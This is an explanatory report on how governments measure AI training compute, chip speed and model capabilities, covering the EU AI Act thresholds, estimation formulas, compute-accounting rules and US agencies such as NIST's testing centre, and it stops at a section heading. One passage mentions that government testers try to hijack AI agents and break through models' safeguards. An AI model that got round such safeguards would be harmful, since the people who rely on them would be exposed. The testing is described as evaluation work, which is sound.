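# How governments measure AI computing resources and capabilities

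## What governments measure about AI, and which agencies do it

Governments measure artificial intelligence (AI) in four main ways. They count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, rate the speed of the chips that perform them, estimate how much arithmetic the finished model needs each time someone uses it, and test what the model can do. Officials use the results to decide which developers must report to a regulator, which chips need an export licence and which models a security agency should examine before release. Standards institutes, regulators, research bodies and intelligence agencies share this work, but only some of them can compel companies to provide information.

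### How developers train and run a model

An AI model is in effect a very long formula. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, software sets these numbers by feeding the model data, comparing its output with what the data contain, and adjusting the parameters slightly so that the next output comes closer. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure the size of a training set in tokens.

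Most developers keep adjusting the model after this first, large stage. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to legal questions. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's attempts at tasks and adjust its parameters, or weights, to favor whatever scored well. Running the finished model is called inference. According to AIwire (2024), a trade publication on technical computing, training determines the weights, which then guide the model when someone queries it.

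### Amounts, speeds and scores

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Computers can store a number with a fractional part as a floating-point number, which consists of a whole number of fixed length and a scaling factor, much as 0.00325 can be written as 325 × 10^-5. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*, defines a FLOP as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25 and then adding 0.5 takes two FLOPs.

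The number of flops in a calculation depends partly on convention. The mathematician Nick Higham recalls that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as one flop until the 1989 edition of a standard textbook counted it as two (Higham (2023)). An old lecture slide, Netlib's *Terms*, counts a division or a square root as four flops and a logarithm as eight. These less common operations hardly matter for AI, because most of what the models do is "just multiplying big tables of numbers together", as the physicist Anthony Aguirre told ABC News in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024).

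Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, treats it as a quantity rather than a rate. A training run that takes 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) has a training compute of 10^25 FLOP, whether it lasts a month or a year.

Hardware speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). In *peak FLOPS*, Lockwood calculates the speed of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The chip has 528 circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and each performs 1,024 operations per clock tick. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, that gives about 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The chip's general-purpose circuits perform 66.9 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so a speed figure means little without the number format.

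A chip's speed multiplied by its running time gives the number of operations it performs. One H100 at its full 16-bit speed would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H100s would need about a month at 40 per cent utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed achieved in real work.

Inference compute is the arithmetic a model performs when it is used. A language model performs very roughly two operations per parameter for every token it handles, so a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. That is a hundred-billionth of the arithmetic in a training run of 10^25 operations. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would match the training run in 100 days, and a measurement that covered only training would count none of this use.

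Capability scores have no common unit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises, for example, scores 75 per cent, and that score is only as informative as the exercises. Evaluators also ask experts to probe a model by hand, or they measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Heim objects to basing law on benchmarks because they date quickly and a developer can shift a score without much changing what the model can do.

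### The "per second" mistake

FLOP counts floating-point operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed each second, and people often confuse the two. In September 2024, ABC News reported that developers had to notify the US government of any model trained on 10^26 "floating-point operations per second", which it spelled out as 100 septillion "calculations each second". The executive order behind the rule, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 operations in total. No existing machine can perform 10^26 operations per second, which would take about 100 billion H100s running at peak speed.

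The law firm WilmerHale made the same mistake in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which described the EU's measure of training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". This is a contradiction because operations per second is a rate, not a total. The recital in the EU's AI Act describes the measure as the "cumulative amount of computation" in floating-point operations, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

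Much of the confusion between amount and speed comes from the letter s. In "flops" it can mark a plural or stand for "second", and Higham records both uses. A commenter under a forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, reported that engineers write FLOPs for the amount and FLOPS for the speed, a distinction that is lost if an editor changes the capitals. The post itself recommends using only FLOP or FLOP/s. Heim also recommends FLOP for the amount, but would prefer that legislators write "operations", because chips may one day train models with arithmetic other than floating-point. He also points out that Biden's order contained a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed, which is where "per second" appeared in the order.

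### Why a government wants a number

Governments most often measure AI to decide whom a rule covers. A legislator who wants to regulate the most capable models, often called frontier models, needs a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it builds the model. Training compute suits this because developers plan it in advance. It also rises with cost. Heim estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), the EU sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25, while California and New York use 10^26. EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products) carries systemic risk if it exceeds the EU threshold. Its provider must then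 assess and mitigate that risk, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

Some critics object to regulating AI models by the amount of computation they use. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, quoted by ABC News, said that curing cancer might take a model with 10^26 operations. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research division, found "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk. Aguirre granted that the thresholds don't capture exactly what their supporters want, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. Heim makes the narrower and more defensible argument that crossing a threshold should trigger only a closer look. Horowitz's cancer model would then face the burden of questions and perhaps tests, but not a ban. This doesn't answer Hooker's objection, because examiners relying on a bad proxy would look at the wrong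 models.

Export controls rate chips by speed because a licensing officer can work it out from the specifications, but cannot know what a buyer will train on a chip in three years' time. The US rating, total processing performance, is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

Governments also measure computing resources to plan national capacity. A ministry that wants its universities to train their own models has to know how many suitable chips the country has, how fast they are and who may use them. For this purpose, planners need to measure the speed of the installed hardware. The training compute of a particular model is useful only for estimating how much computing a similar model would require.

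Governments also measure dangerous abilities, which officials would like to find before criminals or foreign governments do. President Trump wrote in the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" and call for coordinated action across agencies. Under that order, officials can designate a model as a covered frontier model because of its advanced cyber capabilities. A count of operations may help officials find such models, but they can confirm a model's capabilities only by testing it.

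### Who does the measuring

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles most of the technical work on AI standards and testing. NIST is part of the Commerce Department. It develops measurement methods and guidelines that AI companies may adopt, but it does not regulate those companies. Its Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy and helps draft technical standards. Another NIST unit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests the models themselves.

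NIST (2026) described the centre's testing in slides from March 2026, when the centre still had its previous name. Staff run automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and assess whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also evaluate Chinese models soon after release and try to hijack AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agreements with leading developers give the centre access to models before and after release. The developers also waive their terms of service so that staff can try to break through a model's safeguards without breaching a contract.

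NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the agreements as voluntary and the evaluations as unclassified. According to the same page, the centre also represents US interests abroad against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. A body that both measures American models and argues for them overseas has at least a mild conflict of interest, though its findings on a particular model may be sound.

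The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs legally binding export controls and so decides which chips need a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications intelligence, protects the government's most sensitive networks, and knows things about hacking that a civilian institute cannot publish. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government systems and critical infrastructure such as power and water. Both the NSA and CISA are members of a testing task force that NIST's centre chairs.

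In the EU, the central role belongs to a regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act attaches duties to an amount of computation, so guidance was needed on how to calculate it. In a consultation text republished by Open Future (2025), the Commission announced that it would issue guidelines on estimating the resources used in training. Those guidelines (European Commission, 2025) include an annex on training compute. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, supplies technical research for such work but has no enforcement role.

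Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body that tests advanced models, which makes it more like CAISI than the AI Office. According to NIST's news list, the British and American institutes have tested models together, including one that its developer had not yet released. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly wealthy countries, works on shared definitions and comparable statistics rather than testing models for release or licensing chips. Without these definitions and statistics, two countries' figures for national computing capacity may not refer to the same thing.

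### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American centre has had three names in three years, and documents under all of them remain in use. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's 2023 order assigned to develop evaluation standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last two acronyms differ by only one letter, and NIST's pages still carry older reports under CAISI.

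The latest change is to the terminology. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

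Trump's order defines superintelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans have set. This is far broader than the usual industry meaning, a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and it includes spam filters. When NIST now invites comments on a draft about "SI-driven uplift", it is using a new label for what it used to call AI, and is not claiming that any model has surpassed human abilities.

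Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the State Department and the Department of Energy used both the old and new terms on the same pages. NIST's 2017 topic page, since retitled *Super intelligence*, still links to the institute's AI Risk Management Framework under that name. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

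The legal definition could still change. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose statutory language for "super intelligence". Congress would have to enact that language. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in early December that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near actual superintelligence.

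## Estimating how many operations a training run used

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the number and speed of their chips or from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains both methods with worked examples. The guidelines do not bind providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider may use either method, or another of its own, to work out whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Separate rules determine which work counts toward the total.

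### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. Developers often publish the product of N and L, expressed in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most developers use for training. For example, 1,000 GPUs running for ten hours make 10,000 GPU-hours.

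The Commission does not name the models in its examples. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which is 720 million GPU-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 per cent, and gets about 10^23 FLOP. Model H, a language model, took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and the same utilisation, it used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Model H used about six times as many operations as Model B in less than twice as many GPU-hours, because the H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100.

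If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the cluster contains several types of chip, the provider uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four inputs. A developer can take the number of chips and the hours from its logs and the peak speed from a data sheet, but has to measure or guess how much of that speed the chips achieved. Chips lose time waiting for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. At 20 per cent, Model B's total would be 4.3 × 10^22 operations, and at 60 per cent it would be 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission generally treats language and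 text-to-image models as general-purpose above 10^23, so the assumed utilisation could determine whether such a model is above the threshold.

A developer measures utilisation by dividing the number of operations one training step requires by the time the step takes, then comparing the resulting speed with the chips' peak. Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) gives an example with 576 H100s. Each step processed 252 sequences of text, at 2.17 × 10^16 operations per sequence, and took 11.24 seconds. That is about 845 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 43 per cent of the peak for the number format used. The "GPU utilisation" figure on an ordinary monitoring screen usually shows the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, so it can be close to 100 per cent while the chip runs at less than half its peak speed.

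This way of measuring utilisation uses an operation count taken from the model's design, so the two methods are not fully independent. If a developer measures U this way and counts only productive hours, the hardware method produces the same operation count used to calculate U.

### Why the number format matters for speed but not for the total

Chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100's peak roughly doubles, to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In Nvidia's benchmark, 576 of these chips would need 98 days at 55 per cent utilisation to train Llama 3.1 405B on a trillion tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, and 62 days at 44 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The formula gives about 2.65 × 10^24 FLOP for both, because the chips do the same number of operations and only the speed differs.

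Under the Commission's rule, all operations count equally, whatever their precision, so these two runs would have the same training compute in law. Precision matters only for choosing H. Combining the 16-bit run's hours and utilisation with the peak speed for 8-bit numbers would wrongly double the total. When a run uses different formats in different phases, the developer has to calculate each phase separately, using the peak speed for that phase's format.

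Counting operations equally at every precision is sensible if precision makes little difference to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues argue that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The chip ratings in US export controls, by contrast, do account for precision.

The rule is harder to apply to experimental models that shrink each parameter to a single bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual count for such a model might fall by a factor of nearly 40. But they derive this factor from energy use, and an addition that uses a fraction of the energy of a multiplication is still one operation. Heim also noted in 2024 that the EU's limit refers only to floating-point operations, whereas President Biden's executive order covered "integer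 or floating-point operations". A developer who trained a model largely with integer arithmetic could therefore argue that much of the work did not count toward the EU limit.

### Counting from the model's design

The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For many language models it reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes during training.

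The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. The chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the software works back through the model's layers to calculate how to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four per parameter.

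The Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training used about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer chooses both numbers when it plans the run, so it can do this calculation before training starts. It can also use the hardware method in advance, but only by predicting the utilisation.

A parameter takes 4 operations per token instead of 6 if the developer freezes it, or leaves it unchanged while training the rest. The software still has to pass the error back through the frozen layers, but it doesn't calculate how to change them. If a developer fine-tuned one billion parameters of a ten-billion-parameter model and froze the others, each token would take about 42 billion operations instead of 60 billion.

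### Where the short formula fails

The Commission offers the formula only for "some dense large language models", in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters that are active for each token. A model might have 600 billion parameters, activate 40 billion for each token and train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presumed systemic risk, while counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold.

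A simpler mistake is to count repeated data only once. D is the number of tokens processed, which may be much larger than the number in the dataset. The Commission's Model G has 2.6 billion parameters and went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the total is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give a figure 164 times too small.

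The formula also leaves out work that grows with the length of the text. Nearly all large language models use attention, a procedure that compares each token with the other tokens in the passage. The number of operations this takes depends on the number of layers in the model, the length of the passage and the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In Nvidia's count for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the comparisons add about 8 per cent to the formula's total when passages are 8,192 tokens long. At 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, the total is about 2.3 times what the formula gives. Nvidia's count is somewhat high because it includes comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not use.

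The European Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote, but its test is almost certainly wrong. The footnote allows the formula if a model's parameters greatly outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its context, which is the text the model can take in at once. A model with a billion parameters would pass with a context of a billion tokens, although attention would then account for nearly all of the operations. The test should compare the context with the model's width, which is probably what the Commission meant to write. Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, would easily pass that test at 8,192 tokens, where a twelfth of the context is 683. At 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is 10,923, which is too close to the width for the formula to be reliable.

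The number of parameters is also not enough to estimate the operations used to train some image models. These models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the picture's size. Their developers have to count operations in more detail or use the hardware method.

### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense language model released in July 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper by Meta's Llama Team, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total the paper reports.

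For the hardware method, Meta's summary of the model in Microsoft's online catalogue gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. That equals about 78 days on 16,384 chips, the largest number Meta used. The Llama Team measured a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage of training, with 41 per cent for passages of ordinary length on 16,384 chips. At 41 per cent, the total is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a fifth more than the architecture method gives.

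Part of the gap comes from attention. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation raises the architecture estimate to 4.06 × 10^25 operations. The increase is small because Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and used much longer ones for only about 5 per cent of the data.

Lost time could explain the rest. During one 54-day period, the Llama Team recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to faulty or suspect hardware. The team still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. If the GPU-hours include the interruptions and 10 per cent of them were lost, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost the same as the detailed count. The close agreement is partly luck, because 90 per cent is only a lower bound on the useful time and Meta does not break down the GPU-hours, which may include fine-tuning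 after the main run.

| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Main inputs | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count (Erben and colleagues) | As above, plus attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware method | 30.84 million GPU-hours, 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware method, 10% of time lost | As above, with 10% fewer hours | 4.05 × 10^25 |
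| Hardware method, assumed utilisation | 30.84 million GPU-hours, 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The last row uses the 50 per cent that the Commission assumes in its own examples. Nvidia's benchmark would have been an even worse guide for an outsider. Nvidia achieved about 54 per cent with the same model and type of chip, but on 2,304 chips instead of 16,384 and with different software settings. Applying that figure to Meta's GPU-hours gives 5.9 × 10^25 operations. All of these totals are far above 10^25, so the choice of method doesn't affect the model's legal position, although it would for a model a quarter of the size.

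### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because exact figures are hard to get, especially before training has finished. Providers must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. When they notify the Commission that a model has reached the limit, they report the total to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25.

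With a 30% margin of error, an estimate near the limit of 10^25 FLOP doesn't establish whether a training run exceeded it. A provider that estimates 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may have used anything from 0.56 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the limit. A provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used only 0.98 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be above or below the limit.

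The margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the limit to 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below the limit to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use during and after training, and to notify the Commission if the total is going to reach 10^25. A provider whose estimate is 0.8 × 10^25 would be prudent to replace assumed utilisation with measured utilisation as soon as the run is under way.

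Erben and colleagues are not very worried about errors of this size because legal limits on training compute usually differ by factors of ten. They are right about most models, since it hardly matters whether a regulator thinks a run took 2 × 10^25 operations or 4 × 10^25. But a provider whose estimate is just below a limit is actually above it, and faces extra duties, if the estimate is 30 per cent too low.

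### How closely the methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 pairs of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, for models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. These developers were unusually open, so the result may not hold for companies that publish less.

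The two methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, which can exceed the 30 per cent error the rule allows. The margin is a percentage of the figure the provider reports. Suppose one method gives 1.0 × 10^25 operations and the other gives 1.4 × 10^25. If the provider reports the lower figure, the margin extends up to only 1.3 × 10^25 and excludes the higher estimate. If it reports the higher figure, the margin extends down to 0.98 × 10^25 and just includes the lower one. A cautious provider therefore has a reason to report the larger number.

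The study proposes that providers calculate both figures and report an average. The main text recommends the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, while the annex recommends the harmonic mean. For two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the two averages are within 2 per cent of each other, so the inconsistency hardly matters. A more serious weakness is that if one estimate is right and the other is wrong because someone used the wrong peak speed, the average is also wrong. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and a provider may report a single estimate.

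Erben and colleagues would choose the hardware method for regulation if they had to pick one. It is simple, works for any type of model, and does not require a company to reveal a model's design or the size of its dataset. But it cannot easily separate different kinds of work that run on the same chips, so a regulator that wanted to count only some training techniques would need the architecture method.

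### The lack of a formal standard

In 2025 Erben and colleagues found that "no standardised methodology exists" for measuring training compute across different architectures and ways of training. Neither their guidance nor the Commission's annex relies on a standard for counting these operations from the main international bodies, ISO/IEC and IEEE. The IEEE's standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, specifies number formats and how to round results, but it does not cover how to add up the operations in a training run.

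The nearest equivalent is voluntary guidance that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published in 2024. The companies behind it are among those that the limits are meant to cover. Erben and colleagues started from this guidance because several large developers already supported it, but they had to add to it to cover the EU's broader idea of cumulative training compute.

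A formal standard would be hard to write while training methods keep changing. Developers have disclosed little about how they use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, and Erben and colleagues say they need more technical detail before they can give firm advice on counting the operations this training uses. Until there is a standard, two providers can make different but reasonable assumptions about identical training runs and report different totals to the Commission. The description of the method that accompanies each total is therefore as important as the number.

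## Which computation counts toward a model's total

The estimating formulas give the number of operations in one piece of work, such as a training run. To compare a model with a legal limit, its developer also has to decide which pieces of work to add together. Besides the main training run, a developer may try out ideas on small models, generate training data with another model, train a separate model to grade answers, and test the result for weeks. Which of these the developer counts can determine whether the model exceeds the limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists this choice among the unresolved questions.

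### The EU's general rule

The EU starts from recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles. Under the recital, the total covers the computation for everything that is meant to make the model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are pre-training (the first, large training run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (data that a model has produced).

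Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. The Commission set this general rule because techniques change too quickly for a complete list. It gives examples of what counts and what doesn't, and warns that the list of exclusions may change. The Commission's reading is also not final, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

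The Commission uses this broad total only when assessing systemic risk. For other models, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer can therefore have two correct figures for one model. The developer compares the narrow figure with 10^23, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and the broad figure with 10^25.

The Commission also treats the large pre-training run and everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, even after release, as part of a single model. A provider that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and later trains it for another 1.5 × 10^24 would therefore cross the limit while customers were already using it.

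### Work that developers have to count

Every operation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters counts, whatever the purpose of the change. The Commission makes no exception for training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advise against such an exception because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate.

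On the natural reading of the general rule, a developer using reinforcement learning counts the operations that produce the model's attempts, including attempts that scored badly, as well as those that adjust the parameters.

The computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a model's total if the data are not publicly accessible. This includes the computation for samples the developer later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100, because it could not have selected the ten without generating the rest. The rule applies regardless of who generated the data, so a developer that buys a private synthetic dataset needs the seller's figure or its own estimate.

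Developers sometimes merge several trained models by averaging their weights, or start a new model from the weights of an old one. In both cases the Commission adds the compute used to produce the earlier weights to the new model's total. Otherwise a developer could train a model in stages, call each stage a new model and report only the compute for the last stage.

### Work that developers can leave out

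The computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. Much of the text on the internet now comes from models, and a company that collects it cannot know how many operations produced each page.

Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, do not count if they are used only to learn what the model can do and do not make it more capable.

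The total also excludes compute used for exploratory research, which improves later models only through what people learn from it. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data are excluded for the same reason, though this fits poorly with the rule that discarded samples count. If a developer filters one large batch and keeps a tenth, the compute for the whole batch counts, but if it tries ten recipes and abandons nine, the compute for those nine apparently does not. The sensible test is whether the developer needed the discarded output to find the output it kept.

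The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", usually a larger one. The compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. The European Commission gives no reason, but Erben and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much the teacher's training contributed to the student, and that the teacher's owner may not disclose how much compute it used. UltraFeedback, a dataset they cite, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that have not published their compute.

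The total excludes the training of auxiliary models, probably for the same reason. These include reward models, which score the main model's answers, and value functions, which predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out.

The last exclusion is for calculations repeated to save memory. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. This repeated work adds nothing to what the model learns. A developer that recalculates all the activations performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so counting every operation would make the total about a third too high.

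### A model close to the limit

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, 5 per cent above the EU's threshold, but leaving out the synthetic data reduces it to 9.5 × 10^24, 5 per cent below.

| What the developer adds up | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
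| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus synthetic data, counting only the tenth it kept | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus all the synthetic data it generated (the Commission's rule) | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, with a teacher trained on 4 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, if the teacher's training counted | 5.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The developer could apparently get below the limit by publishing the dataset, since publicly accessible data do not count. Public data have benefits, but publishing the dataset would not change the model or its capabilities.

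If a teacher model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations generated the synthetic data, the student's total would still be 1.05 × 10^25, because it includes the operations used to run the teacher but not those used to train it. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters performs about 10^12 operations per token, so it can generate about a trillion tokens with 10^24 operations.

The answer is less clear if the same company trained both models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats the original model's compute as carrying over to versions made by distillation or quantisation. A smaller variant would then be a general-purpose model whenever the larger one was. This is convincing for quantisation, which only rounds the parameters to store them in fewer bits, but for distillation it seems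 to contradict the explicit exclusion.

The European Commission's broad view of a model gives the blog's reading some support. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it unclear where a model begins and ends, and it treats all later work by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. If a provider distils its own 4 × 10^25 FLOP model, the student might therefore have the teacher's legal status, whatever the student's own total. A different company that distilled the same teacher would have a much better case for relying on the exclusion.

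### The Joint Research Centre study's framework

Erben and colleagues propose a framework that they call inclusionary by default. A developer counts a technique unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. In doubtful cases, the computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state.

The second question is whether only this model can use the work or any developer could reuse it. A dataset of solved mathematics problems is as useful for training one model as another, so the study treats the computation used to make it like the work of writing a textbook. When a teacher model produces detailed predictions to correct a particular student model during training, that computation is part of the student's training.

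AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is the study's clearest case for inclusion. Before each move, the system searched through possible continuations, and the result became a training example. Under the study's test, the whole search counts toward the total. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while training on the move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The positions also reflected the system's level of play at the time and would have been much less useful to a different model.

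In the study's second, harder case, the research institute AllenAI tuned its model Tülu 405B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Several models, including an earlier version of Tülu, answered a set of prompts, and another capable model graded the answers. AllenAI then calculated how likely the earlier version was to give each answer and used those probabilities as a reference when training the new version.

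Under the study's test, the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades is excluded because other developers could reuse them, while the compute for the reference probabilities counts because they are useless for any other model. The reference probabilities and the training itself took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used for the original model. Developers can use the framework to decide what to count, but the decision hardly affects the total here. The average score across the tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2, so a developer can improve a model noticeably with very little compute.

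To avoid such bookkeeping, the paper proposes letting developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. It uses 20 per cent because that is slightly larger than the usual disagreement between estimates. But near a limit, leaving out that much can change which side a model falls on. In the worked example, reinforcement learning is 16 per cent of the total once the reusable synthetic data are excluded. A developer could therefore leave out both the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning, and report 8 × 10^24 for a model that the Commission would put at 1.05 × 10^25.

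### Where the study and the Commission disagree

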